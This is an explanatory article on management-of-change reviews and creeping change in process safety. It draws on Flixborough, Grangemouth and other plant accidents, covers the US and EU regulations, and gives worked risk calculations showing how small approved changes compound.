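# Creeping change and management-of-change reviews in process safety

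## Why plants review changes: safeguards, hazard analysis and the Flixborough explosion

Management of change (MOC) is the procedure by which the operator of a hazardous plant describes, assesses, approves and records a modification before making it. Chemical plants, refineries and offshore platforms use it because a modification can defeat protections that the original designers built in, sometimes without anyone noticing. MOC has a known weakness that engineers call creeping change, in which many small changes can add up to a significant one while nobody assesses the total. The idea of a formal change review was not yet widespread on 1 June 1974, when an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, near Scunthorpe in England, killed 28 people. Two months earlier, staff had replaced a cracked reactor with a length of pipe.

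### The bypass at Flixborough

The works belonged to Nypro (UK) and made caprolactam, the raw material of one kind of nylon. One section blew air through hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, in a chain of six reactors. They ran at 155°C and a pressure of about 8.8 kg/cm² (1 kg/cm² is close to one atmosphere), and each stood 14 inches lower than the one before so that the liquid flowed by gravity. On the evening of 27 March staff found cyclohexane leaking from Reactor 5, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack some six feet long in its steel shell. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official Court of Inquiry, traces the crack to nitrates in cooling water that staff had used to dilute small leaks of cyclohexane. Nitrates corrode steel under stress.

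Managers met that morning. They decided to take Reactor 5 out, join Reactor 4 to Reactor 6 with a pipe, and restart with the remaining five. Only the area engineer was seriously worried about restarting before anyone had inspected the other reactors or found out why Reactor 5 had cracked. Everyone else took the connection for a routine plumbing job and did not notice that the two ends of the pipe would be at different heights. The post of works engineer had been vacant since early in the year, and the two most senior managers were chemical engineers with no mechanical training.

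The openings in the reactors were 28 inches wide, and the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20. Staff checked that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow, and that a straight one would hold the working pressure. But this pipe was not straight. To cope with the difference in height they welded three lengths into a dog-leg, which they bolted between two existing bellows, the concertina-like steel sections that let hot pipework expand. Pressure inside such an assembly pushes outward at both ends with a thrust *PA*, the pressure times the cross-section of the bellows. Here the thrusts were about 38 tonnes each, and because the ends were at different heights they did not act along the same line, so together they tried to turn the pipe. If the lines of thrust lie 2*e* apart and the centres of the bellows 2*L* apart, each bellows has to resist a sideways force of

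*F* = *PA* × *e* / *L*

which at Flixborough came to about 2.8 tonnes. Bellows in normal service should carry no sideways force at all.

Nobody did this calculation, and the only drawing of the pipe was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the British Standard for pipework or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which warned against using two bellows out of line in one pipe without adequate support. Four scaffold poles supported the pipe. They were meant to carry its weight during assembly, and nothing held it down or stopped it moving sideways. The area engineer had sketched proper supports, fixed to the base of the reactors, but no one built them and he did not insist.

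Before restarting, staff filled the system with nitrogen at up to 9 kg/cm² and looked for leaks. The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm², and a strength test to the British Standard would have gone higher. The Court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the bypass and prevented the disaster. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists among the failings that no one pressure-tested the installed pipework. The Court's account supports the narrower claim that staff tested for leaks but never for strength.

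The bypass held through April and May. On 1 June, during a start-up after repairs elsewhere, it tore loose, and the escaping vapour exploded at about 4.53 in the afternoon. Eighteen of the dead were in the control room. Why it failed that day is still disputed, partly because the explosion destroyed the instrument records. The Court concluded that pressure and temperature were somewhat more severe than before, though no worse than careful operators could be expected to allow, and it rejected a rival theory that a nearby 8-inch pipe failed first. HSE still mentions a fire at that pipe as a possible cause. *Flixborough 50 Years On*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes later experiments that point to water mixing suddenly with hot cyclohexane, which raised the pressure by almost 4 bar. The dispute has limited bearing on change review because, on the assessment the magazine quotes, even a pressure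 rise of that size would probably not have ruptured a well-built plant.

The Court considered the plant well designed and blamed the disaster on "a modification which destroyed its integrity". It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that a competent person inspect and test any pressure system holding hazardous material after a significant modification and before restart. It asked for special care over decisions normally made by someone whose post is vacant. It thought such a combination of errors very unlikely ever to recur.

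That last judgment fits the bypass better than it fits the cooling water. Writing in the same anniversary series, the chemical engineer Richard Mundy argues in *Flixborough 50 Years On* that the water was also a change, and an easy one to overlook because it did not come from the engineers. Even a formal review might have missed the danger unless it included both a chemist who understood the water and an engineer who understood corrosion. Kerin (2024), in *Process Safety*, finds both deliberate and creeping change at Flixborough, using the second term for the slow deterioration of equipment, which most obviously fits the cracking shell. The accident therefore began with the cooling water, a minor habit that no one thought of as a modification, although people remember only the reckless bypass.

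### Process safety and layers of protection

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases from plants that handle hazardous materials. Personal safety deals with injuries, which *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) lists as slips, trips, falls, burns and cuts. The Baker report itself, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), stressed the importance of distinguishing the two. The panel had examined BP's refineries after a catastrophic accident at Texas City in 2005. A company can do well at one kind of safety and badly at the other. The Court found that Nypro was very safety-conscious, with an able safety manager and a proper system for everyday hazards, but none of this helped with the bypass.

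Because any single part can fail, designers put several safeguards between a fault and an accident. A safeguard may be a piece of equipment, an automatic function or a human action, and it either prevents the accident or limits the harm. The Court compared this to the dual braking system on a car, where the second circuit greatly reduces the danger if the first fails, although the second could fail too. Flixborough had several safeguards against excess pressure. An automatic valve released gas to the flare stack, operators could also release it by hand, and safety valves set at 11 kg/cm² served as a backup to both.

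Layers only add protection if they are independent, meaning one cause cannot disable several of them together. Flixborough's defences against a combustible gas mixture were not fully independent. If oxygen in the waste gas rose above 4%, instruments cut off the air supply and flushed the reactors with nitrogen. A separate trip did the same if the nitrogen store ran low. But a single timer set the length of both flushes, and anyone in the control room could easily reach behind the panel and turn it to zero. Both flushes also drew on the same nitrogen.

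Dependence can be harder to spot than a shared timer. One technician used to let the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² during start-up before venting it. The Court saw no danger in this with the plant as originally designed, because the safety valves would have dealt with any serious excess. But that protection depended on every pipe and vessel surviving up to 11 kg/cm², and the bypass was liable to burst well below that. Nobody had changed the safety valves, and they presumably still worked, but they no longer protected the plant. A review of only the changed component will miss this. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* advises companies to consider all parts of the plant, because the effects of a change may appear far from its source.

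### Hazard analysis, one line at a time

To know which safeguards a change might affect, a company needs a record of what each one is for. That record comes from a process hazard analysis (PHA), a structured team study of what could go wrong in a process and which safeguards prevent it. US operators must update it at least every five years. The most familiar method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team takes the plant's piping diagram section by section and combines words such as "more", "less", "no" or "reverse" with quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature to identify possible deviations from the intended operation. For each credible deviation, the team records the causes, consequences and existing safeguards, and any action it thinks necessary.

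No such study of the bypass took place, but the Court's description of the start-up contains enough to reconstruct one line:

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pressure in the reactors during start-up | Too much nitrogen at the outset, overheating, or a nitrogen leak into the system | A pipe or vessel bursts; cyclohexane escapes and its vapour explodes | Operators vent gas by hand; safety valves open at 11 kg/cm² | Test every pressurised part, including the bypass, to above 11 kg/cm² before restart |

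The fourth column omits the automatic pressure valve because it was out of action during warm-up. The valve never closed completely, so operators shut the hand valves on either side of it to avoid losing nitrogen. A team that listed safeguards from the diagram alone, without asking which of them work in each phase of operation, would have wrongly counted this valve.

A conventional HAZOP identifies hazards and, as HSE notes, gives no likelihood for them. Where a hazard remains after the team's actions, someone has to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and for that engineers use the probability of failure on demand: the chance that a safeguard does not work at the moment it has to. They start from the frequency of the initiating event, the fault that begins the sequence, and multiply it by the failure probability of each safeguard in turn:

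accident frequency = frequency of initiating event × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

The figures in this example for the line above are invented. Excess nitrogen drives the pressure dangerously high once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. Operators fail to vent in time on one occasion in ten, and the safety valves fail to open on one in a hundred. The expected frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 bursts a year, or one in 10,000 years. If the plant installs a bypass that gives way before the safety valves open, the valves can't prevent this accident. Their failure probability becomes 1, and the frequency rises to 0.01 a year, or one burst in a century. This still understates the risk from the real bypass, which could fail at pressures the operators had no reason to vent.

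The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Strictly, *p*₂ is the chance that the second safeguard fails given that the first has already failed, and a shared part can push that figure close to 1. Suppose an analyst counts the two nitrogen flushes as separate layers, each failing once in a hundred demands. Multiplying those rates suggests that both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But if their shared timer is set to zero 1% of the time, both are lost on at least one demand in a hundred, and the calculation has overstated the protection about a hundredfold. It is hard to know whether the failure rates and independence assumed on paper still describe the plant, and any modification can make them wrong.

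### How change review became a legal duty

Europe legislated first, with the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982). It is known as the Seveso Directive, after the Italian town that suffered a toxic release in 1976, and Flixborough was among the accidents behind it. If a modification "could have significant consequences" for major-accident hazards, Article 6 required the company to revise its safety measures and, where necessary, inform the authorities in advance. Someone must first decide that a modification is significant, so a small one judged alone may never qualify.

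In the United States, the push for change reviews came from later accidents, above all the 1984 gas release at Bhopal in India, which killed more than 2,000 people. Afterwards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, found that its existing standards dealt mainly with routine exposure to chemicals, not large accidental releases. It proposed a new rule in July 1990. That November, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require OSHA to issue a chemical process safety standard that included written procedures for managing change to process chemicals, technology, equipment and facilities. The final rule, OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), appeared on 24 February 1992 and took effect on 26 May. According to the index of notices in OSHA's *Federal Register*, the agency suspended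 four of the rule's paragraphs in June, including the one on management of change, and reinstated them in August.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in 1996 with a rule to protect the public and the environment as well as workers. According to a passage quoted in the Louisiana Law Blog's *Up-to-date Process Safety Information*, the rule adopted most of OSHA's requirements with minor changes. The paragraph on change was among those adopted. In December of that year, the second Seveso directive, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), made "management of change" a required part of a company's safety management system, with procedures for planning modifications. It kept a separate duty to review the safety report when a modification could have significant repercussions. Its successor, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU*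 (2012), also has an article on modifications.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to withdraw several requirements it had added to its Risk Management Program rule in 2024 and to bring the rule closer to OSHA's. In August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final version before the end of the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). The proposal does not alter OSHA's separate requirement to manage change.

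## How a management-of-change review works

OSHA's rule leaves each company to write its own MOC procedure, but the following invented example shows the usual steps. Suppose a plant needs to move 10% more solvent from a storage tank to a reactor. A production supervisor proposes swapping the transfer pump for one with a larger impeller, the spinning wheel that throws the liquid outward. The new pump fits the same bolts and pipes, and fitters could install it in a day.

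### A larger pump, from request to close-out

The supervisor or the engineer responsible for the area begins by filling in a change form. US law does not prescribe a particular form, but an advisory appendix in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the online text of the US rule as of August 2026, lists items a typical form may include, such as the purpose of the change, its technical basis, safety considerations, affected documents, approvals and, for a temporary change, its duration.

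Someone also has to decide whether the pump needs a review. The rule exempts a replacement in kind, defined as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". The 1990 draft used the phrase without defining it. Johnson Wax asked for a definition, and OSHA adopted wording close to a suggestion from Exxon, which had pointed out that the phrase did not mean the same brand and model number. A pump from another manufacturer can therefore be a replacement in kind. A pump with a larger impeller is a change, even if it comes from the same manufacturer, unless the specification allows that size.

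Deciding whether a part is a replacement in kind is harder when its specification covers more than people think to check. Olsen (2022), in *Management of Change Reviews for Small Modifications*, describes a site that replaced obsolete pressure transmitters on a high-pressure gas line. Staff assumed the new transmitters were replacements in kind because they measured the same range. But their bodies had a different pressure rating, and technicians later dealt with a series of leaks. Olsen, a process safety consultant, advises asking a specialist even at this early stage.

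The pump is a change, so the project lead, often the area engineer, now decides which specialists should review it. Olsen calls this step screening and warns that a review will not happen if nobody identifies the need for it. An electrical engineer is perhaps a less obvious choice than a pump engineer. She recommends a separate screening form for process safety, which a skilled practitioner signs off.

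The specialists' calculations supply the technical basis. For pumps of the same design running at the same speed, the flow *Q*, the pressure rise *p* and the power *P* depend on the impeller's diameter *D* roughly as follows:

*Q* ∝ *D*, *p* ∝ *D*², *P* ∝ *D*³

An impeller 10% larger in diameter gives about 10% more flow and 21% more pressure, and needs 33% more power. If the old pump drew 30 kW from a 37 kW motor, the new one will need about 40 kW and overload the motor. If the old pump could raise the outlet pipe to 20 bar against a closed valve, the new one can raise it to about 24 bar. Suppose the pipe is rated for 22 bar and has no relief valve, because the old pump couldn't exceed that rating. With the new pump, closing the valve by mistake can push the pressure above the pipe's rating.

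The hazard assessment has to find consequences like this one. Under OSHA's appendix, a checklist reviewed by an authorised person is enough for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex or significant one, the appendix suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approvals from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. In Britain, HSE advises that a competent person other than the HAZOP chairman decide what level of HAZOP the change needs, if any, taking account of the extent of the change and the worst accident it could cause. In a short HAZOP of the pump, the team would consider "more pressure" in the outlet pipe, identify the closed valve as a cause, and recommend a relief valve or a smaller impeller.

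Specialists disagree about how much review a small change needs. Olsen holds that changes of every size need the same basic process, though small ones involve fewer disciplines, and that one purpose of MOC is to slow things down. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Management of Change* allows companies with lower risks to rely on a general policy and the informal practices of trained employees. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, draws on audits at several sites, where staff complained about collecting signatures from many departments. Laughland worries that people will bypass such a system and suggests a short form for minor changes. A short form could miss the main hazard in the pump example, which lies in a pipe that nobody proposed to touch, so the form is safe only if it requires someone to check that pipe.

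After the assessment, a manager authorises the change. The US rule lets the company decide who may sign, while HSE wants competent people of senior status. The person running the change may not be the best judge of it. Olsen gives the example of a plant engineer who was a licensed mechanical engineer but still sent a temporary pipe replacement to the mechanical engineering group, which knew most about the restrictions on the connector in the design and how long it could safely stay in service.

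Fitters then install the pump, and engineers update the drawings, equipment records and operating instructions. Operators must receive training before start-up, and so must any maintenance and contract workers whose jobs the change affects. Some companies wanted to limit the training requirement to operators, but OSHA refused because a maintenance worker unaware of a change could cause an accident by doing the job the old way.

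The pre-startup safety review is the last check before the pump runs. US law requires one when a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information, the written record of the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment. The pump meets this condition. A small team from operations, maintenance and engineering usually inspects the installation. Before the pump can start, the company must confirm that the installation matches the design specification (for example, that the relief valve has been fitted), that adequate procedures are in place, that training is complete and that the change has met the MOC requirements.

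At close-out, whoever runs the site's MOC system checks that every action is complete and files the form. OSHA's *Detailed MOC Guidelines* recommends a maximum time for updating documents, such as 90 days, and a running log of all reviews. HSE's sequence of studies ends later, with a safety audit after a few months of operation. Companies can neglect these last steps. Laughland describes a refinery that, after an audit, had to define how it formally closed out changes and set up a system to track open ones.

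### What the US rule requires

Paragraph (l) of the US rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, is much shorter than the process it governs. Employers must have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, and to facilities that affect a covered process. Those procedures must ensure that the company addresses five considerations before any change:

1. the technical basis for the proposed change
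2. its impact on safety and health
3. modifications to operating procedures
4. the time period necessary for the change
5. the authorisation it requires

The rest of the paragraph covers training and updating documents. The word "procedures" was a late addition to the list of things that can change. OSHA added it because it agreed with Air Products and Chemicals that a new operating procedure deserved the same scrutiny as new piping.

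The fourth consideration is the only time limit on temporary changes. It requires a company to decide how long the change will last, but the company may choose a week or a year. According to OSHA's appendix, temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets and monitors a limit. When the period ends, the MOC procedure should ensure that equipment and procedures return to their original or designed condition.

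HSE's guidance covers similar steps but applies to changes in people as well as in plant, procedures and substances. The US paragraph does not mention staffing or organisation. After the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, recommended requiring MOC reviews for organisational changes. The text in force in August 2026 still has no such requirement.

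HSE also notes that most companies write their own modification procedures, and these can cover more changes than either regulator does. UKPIA's *Assessment Module 1* (2025), a self-assessment questionnaire from a British oil industry association, includes changes of supplier, changes to a supplier's manufacturing process, and budget cuts or postponements that affect process safety.

### Whether anyone must assess the sum

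The management-of-change paragraph of the US rule lists considerations for a single proposed change and does not explicitly require that change to be assessed together with earlier ones. OSHA received more than 175 comments on its draft of the rule and held hearings that produced almost 4,000 pages of testimony, but nobody commented on the list of considerations.

Other parts of the rule bring in earlier changes indirectly, although no provision explicitly requires anyone to assess their combined effect. Companies must update the process safety information, so the next reviewer should see the plant as it now is. They must also revalidate the PHA every five years to make it consistent with the current process, and OSHA's appendix recommends keeping copies of past changes where the PHA team can find them. A company could also read "impact of change on safety and health" broadly enough to include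 interactions with earlier modifications.

Up-to-date drawings help only if the reviewer compares them with a fixed limit. Suppose the plant settles for a slightly smaller impeller, which can bring the outlet pipe to 21.5 bar against its rating of 22. Two years later, someone proposes to pressurise the storage tank with nitrogen, which would add 1 bar at the pump outlet. A reviewer who checks the total of 22.5 bar against the pipe's rating will reject the proposal, but one who asks only whether 1 bar is a small increase may approve it. The second reviewer is comparing the proposal with a baseline, or earlier state, that already includes the new pump.

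Some guidance nearly covers the cumulative effect of changes. HSE tells companies to take account of previous HAZOPs of the item when deciding how much study a change needs. The consultants in Laughland's paper told a UK power station to refer to existing hazard and risk assessments in its MOC process. Either step could reveal that earlier changes had used up a margin, but neither requires the reviewer to look for this. A search by item can also miss it, since someone assessing the storage tank may never open the pump's HAZOP. Olsen's list of specialist reviews includes compressors and corrosion but not the combined effect of past changes. An explicit check would have to cover which earlier changes affect the same safeguards and whether those safeguards are still adequate with all the changes in place.

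### Two accidents during abnormal operations

A review also depends on people recognising that they are making a change. The CSB's August 2001 safety bulletin *Management of Change* describes two accidents in which staff improvised a response to an abnormal situation.

One was at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, where a delayed coking unit turned heavy, tar-like oil into lighter products and solid coke. Normally, hot oil filled a tall drum, and operators cooled the contents with steam and then water before opening the drum to cut out the coke. On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the power when one drum was about 7% full. Steam production resumed about 12 hours later, but by then tar had plugged the pipe that carried steam into the drum.

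Staff had faced a partly filled drum before, in 1996. They had cooled it with water, and when they opened it, a torrent of water, oil and coke poured out. An internal team recommended written procedures for such drums, but nobody completed them. This time the supervisor ruled out water and left the drum to cool overnight. In the morning he met the operators, with no engineer present. The bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside of the drum read about 230°F (110°C), compared with 800°F (427°C) for a typical full drum. The group decided it could open the drum safely after injecting some steam.

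Only the material next to the walls had cooled. Heat in the core was still breaking the oil down into hot, pressurised vapour, which burst into flames when the operator lowered the bottom cover. The fire killed the supervisor, an operator and four contractors. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

The trouble at the Condea Vista detergent-chemicals plant in Baltimore had begun six weeks earlier with a planned change. The plant stopped adding its catalyst, aluminium chloride, directly to the reactor and began adding powdered aluminium, which formed the catalyst inside. The aluminium was denser, and staff added too much at first, so it settled as sludge and blocked the bottom outlet. A chemist found that the sludge reacted with water and gave off heat and gas, but concluded that water would still be a suitable solvent. He and an engineer recommended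 adding a large surplus of water as fast as possible to absorb the heat.

They went home when the temperature reading steadied, unaware that the sensor was in a stagnant pipe. Two supervisors then agreed by telephone to try a short burst of steam. The one-line instruction to the night shift did not make clear how brief the burst should be. The night shift injected steam continuously, and within minutes the reactor exploded, injuring four people and causing about $13 million of damage.

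CSB judged that a more structured approach could have prevented both accidents, since neither situation was an emergency and staff had time to investigate. It advised companies to apply MOC to operating deviations as well as planned changes. It said they should define safe limits for process conditions, train staff to recognise significant deviations, and have people with the right expertise analyse these deviations before a suitably senior person authorises the work, with any new instructions put in writing.

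OSHA's appendix likewise calls for an MOC review of any operation outside established limits. But Equilon had no written procedure for a partly filled drum, so the operators had no limits by which to recognize a deviation. CSB's advice works best for deviations that someone has foreseen. For unforeseen ones, staff would have to treat the lack of a procedure as a reason to stop and ask for a review. In Baltimore, the improvised cleaning was needed only because the catalyst had been changed earlier. A review of that change could have prevented both problems if the reviewers had checked whether the reactor's agitator could keep a denser powder moving.

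### Counting MOC failures

Estimates of how often MOC failures contribute to accidents range from under 1% to 80%. *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident* (Piong, Chin and colleagues, 2017) cites the 80% figure, which is for large incidents, from an earlier paper. Piong and colleagues themselves examined 630 accidents from 1990 to 2015 and assigned 1,633 causes, of which 149 (9.1%) were MOC failures. They sometimes call the 9.1% a share of accidents, but it is a share of causes. If each of the 149 failures occurred in a different accident, MOC failures contributed to almost 24% of the accidents.

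Studies that count incidents directly can therefore give higher figures without contradicting this one. Baybutt (2016), in *Process Safety Incidents*, found problems with process changes in 34% of 68 completed CSB investigations, and in 39% of the 28 that involved processes covered by the US rule. The incidents had an average of five contributing issues, so the result does not mean that poorly managed changes alone caused a third of them. *Analysis of key contributors to process safety incidents*, based on 63 case studies, gives MOC a share of 14%.

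At the other extreme, Laughland searched the European Union's database of major accidents and found that only 4 of 891 reports, or 0.4%, explicitly mentioned MOC. After reading more than 100 entries, Laughland considered the information very poor and the low count hard to believe. Even a careful investigator could record the same badly planned modification under design, hazard analysis or MOC.

The ranking method can also affect how important MOC appears. Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, studied 79 incidents and did not find MOC among the nine most significant factors. But they based their ranking on the top five factors in each of three severity groups, so a factor that came sixth in every group would have scored zero. In OSHA inspections of the same industry, MOC was among the five most-cited parts of the process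 safety rule.

*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) classified 81 US incidents from 2020 to January 2025, and MOC was again not among the most frequent factors. It used summaries of incidents that CSB had not fully investigated, and a short summary may leave out the history of a modification.

Inspection records show whether companies comply with the rule. In a programme of refinery inspections from 2007 to 2011, OSHA issued 92 citations for MOC, 9% of the total, according to Laughland. Of these, 39 were for failing to establish or implement an MOC system. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019) draws on nearly 25 years as an insurance risk engineer and doubts that companies abuse any part of process safety management more often than MOC, with the possible exception of work permits.

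Researchers can't tell from these figures how many accidents MOC has prevented, because a review that stops a dangerous change leaves no accident to investigate. Suppose that without MOC an industry would have 100 accidents from bad changes and 200 from other causes, and that MOC prevents 90 of the 100. Investigators will then attribute 10 of the remaining 210 accidents, or about 5%, to changes. The percentage would be the same in an industry that had the same 10 and 200 accidents but whose MOC system prevented nothing. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many changes each industry made and how often comparable changes led to accidents with and without a review.

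## What creeping change is and how small changes add up

The MOC failures that investigators count usually involve one modification that was reviewed badly or not at all. Creeping change is harder to count because there may be no single modification to blame, and each one may look harmless even after an accident.

The term "creeping change" spread through Key Programme 4 (KP4), HSE's three-year inspection programme, which assessed 33 ageing oil and gas installations in British waters. By then, half of Britain's fixed North Sea platforms had reached or exceeded their design life, according to Energy Voice's *HSE reveal North Sea findings*. HSE's 2014 *Report on Key Programme 4 (KP4)*, quoted by Cooper and Brooker in *Offshore*, found "insufficient plans in place to manage the consequences of creeping change".

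The idea is probably older. Cooper and Brooker are lawyers who worked on the prosecution that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. They list a failure to manage creeping change among the explosion's underlying causes. They also found the language of the two sets of findings remarkably similar. But they were writing after KP4, so their article doesn't show when HSE first used the phrase.

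*Creeping Changes* (Goff, Wilday and Holroyd, 2015) defines creeping change more fully, as small, often unnoticed changes that can add up to a significant one, and that nobody has put through a hazard study or risk assessment because they are so gradual. It also calls such changes "gradual, unseen and not planned". Goff, Wilday and Holroyd worked at the Health and Safety Laboratory, which had helped HSE analyse the KP4 inspections.

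### Unreviewed changes and approved ones

Many of their examples fit this definition. One is a temporary refuge, a shelter meant to protect offshore workers for up to an hour in a fire or explosion. The steel under it had corroded so badly that the shelter was resting on blocks. Nobody would install a refuge in that condition, but it got that way without anyone proposing a modification, so MOC had nothing to review. Another photograph shows a scaffolding pole directly in front of a nozzle meant to spray a pressure vessel with water during a fire. Both are unreviewed changes, meaning they never entered MOC.

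Goff and colleagues also warn that several MOC processes can interact to cause creeping change. An approved modification is neither unseen nor unplanned, because somebody filled in a form and engineers assessed it. The same is true of the operational risk assessments that offshore companies write when a safeguard is out of action. Several may be in force at once, and their cumulative effect can be hard to judge. Read literally, the definition of creeping change excludes these cases. It includes them only if "no risk assessment" means no assessment of the total effect. That reading is more useful, because a plant can lose its protection whether or not each change was assessed. Accumulated approved changes are changes that each passed MOC but whose combined effect nobody assessed.

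Some cases are hard to classify. When a crane needed repairs to keep its rating for lifting people, some operators lowered the rating instead. This was a deliberate decision and perhaps a reasonable one, since lifting people by crane was out of favour at the time. It became a problem later, when they needed to move people from the platform to another vessel.

These examples come largely from workshops, where people from the industry discussed a list of themes the researchers had drawn up. They are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but they can't show how often each kind of change leads to an accident.

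The distinction matters when a company decides how to look for creeping change. An auditor who walks around the plant and notes every difference from the drawings will find the scaffolding pole. But if the company approved the larger pump and the nitrogen-pressurised tank from the earlier example, both will be on the drawings, and the auditor will see nothing wrong even though together they can exceed the rating of the outlet pipe. An engineer who searches ten years of MOC files for modifications affecting that pipe could find the pump and the nitrogen, but would not find the pole.

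### Four doublings and a shared sensor

The multiplication used for hazard analysis also shows how fast small changes can accumulate. In this invented example, a fault that raises the pressure occurs 0.1 times a year. An operator fails to respond to the alarm with probability 0.1, an automatic shutdown fails with probability 0.1, and a relief valve fails with probability 0.01. If the safeguards are independent, the accident frequency is

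0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

or one accident in 100,000 years.

Over the next few years the company makes four changes. It starts the plant up twice as often, which doubles the number of faults. It gives the operator a second unit to watch, buys a cheaper shutdown valve that sticks more often, and tests the relief valve every two years instead of every year. The last change doubles the relief valve's average probability of failure on demand, because the valve can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. For hidden faults like this, the probability is roughly λ*T*/2, where λ is the failure rate and *T* is the time between tests. At 0.02 failures a year, it is 0.01 with annual testing and 0.02 with testing every two years.

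Suppose each reviewer takes the three figures that are not changing from the original hazard analysis:

| Change | Figure that doubles | Frequency the reviewer calculates | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| More start-ups | Faults: 0.1 to 0.2 a year | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 50,000 years |
| Second unit for the operator | Missed alarm: 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 25,000 years |
| Cheaper shutdown valve | Failed shutdown: 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 12,500 years |
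| Less frequent testing | Failed relief valve: 0.01 to 0.02 | 1 in 50,000 years | 1 in 6,250 years |

The risk is now 16 times its original level. If the company tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years, it should have rejected the fourth change, but all four reviewers found the risk comfortably within that limit. Adding the four increases they found, 0.00001 each, to the original figure gives one accident in 20,000 years, which is less than a third of the real risk.

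As in the pump example, up-to-date figures help only if the reviewer checks the total against a fixed limit. The steps can also be much smaller than a doubling. Ten changes that each raise the risk by 20% multiply it by about six.

The combined effect of several changes depends on which accident sequences they affect. The factor of 16 arises because all four changes affect the same sequence. If a plant has four equally likely sequences and each change doubles the frequency of a different one, the total risk only doubles. An improvement, such as a better relief valve, could offset some of the increase. A company therefore needs to know which changes affect the same sequence, because the number of changes alone is a poor measure of risk.

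Risk can also rise when no safeguard has become less reliable. Return to the original figures and suppose that the alarm and the automatic shutdown each have their own pressure sensor. The alarm's sensor becomes obsolete, so an engineer connects the alarm to the other one. Each safeguard still fails one time in ten. While they were independent, both failed together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Now a faulty sensor disables both. If the sensor fails with probability *s*, and the rest of each safeguard fails with probability *x*, the probability that both fail is

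*s* + (1 − *s*)*x*²

If the sensor causes most of the failures, with *s* = 0.09, *x* must be about 0.011 to keep each safeguard's total at 0.1. The joint probability is then about 0.09, nine times the old figure, and the accident frequency rises to roughly one in 11,000 years. If the sensor is very reliable, with *s* = 0.01, the joint probability is about 0.018. In the worst case, where almost every failure comes from the sensor, this change and the four doublings together would raise the frequency to nearly one in 1,250 years.

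A reviewer who compares each safeguard's failure probability before and after the rewiring will find no difference. The reviewer has to check what the two safeguards have in common, which the drawings may show incorrectly. Workshop participants reported that control circuit diagrams often do not match the installed system.

### Grangemouth: a weak joint, a missing support and 19 start-ups

On 10 June 2000, a fire broke out at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland as operators restarted the catalytic cracker, which turns the heaviest parts of crude oil into motor fuel and other products. Hot, flammable liquid and vapour had escaped from a broken pipe at the foot of a distillation column. Nobody was seriously hurt. HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003) gives a history that goes back almost fifty years.

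The break was at a tee-piece, where a 3-inch branch left a 6-inch line. The drawings from the 1950s specified a forged fitting, but someone, probably during the original construction, used a type that sits on the outside of the larger pipe. Insulation then hid the joint, and nobody corrected the drawings. By the end of October 1986, staff had disconnected a redundant line by removing a valve below the tee-piece. The pipework beyond that valve had helped to support the branch, which now hung from its weld with two other valves attached. Modelling after the fire showed that, without this support, moving loads overstressed the joint.

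Large projects in 1996 and 1998 rebuilt the front end of the unit, which then became difficult to run. In the 11 weeks before the fire, operators attempted 19 start-ups. Each start-up took pipes from ambient conditions towards their working temperature and pressure, and repeated stress like this can crack metal by fatigue. In March 1999, vibration broke a small instrument connection on the same transfer line, and staff repaired it without finding the source of the vibration. An operator noticed the line shaking twice in May 2000, but the information did not reach the engineers responsible for the pipework.

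Changes that each speed up fatigue can multiply each other's effects. For welded steel, engineers commonly assume that the number of stress cycles a joint can survive is proportional to 1/*S*³, where *S* is the size of the stress in each cycle. If a missing support doubles the stress, the joint uses up its life eight times as fast. If the plant then starts up twice as often, the rate doubles again, to 16 times the original. These figures are not estimates for Grangemouth, but a modification from the 1980s and operating trouble in the late 1990s could have combined in the same way there.

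HSE concluded only that the combination probably caused the failure. The fire had damaged the broken surfaces, and the laboratory couldn't tell whether the cracks had grown slowly in normal operation or quickly under the higher stresses of start-up and shutdown. The evidence for the wrong tee-piece and the missing support is therefore stronger than the evidence that the last 19 start-ups contributed.

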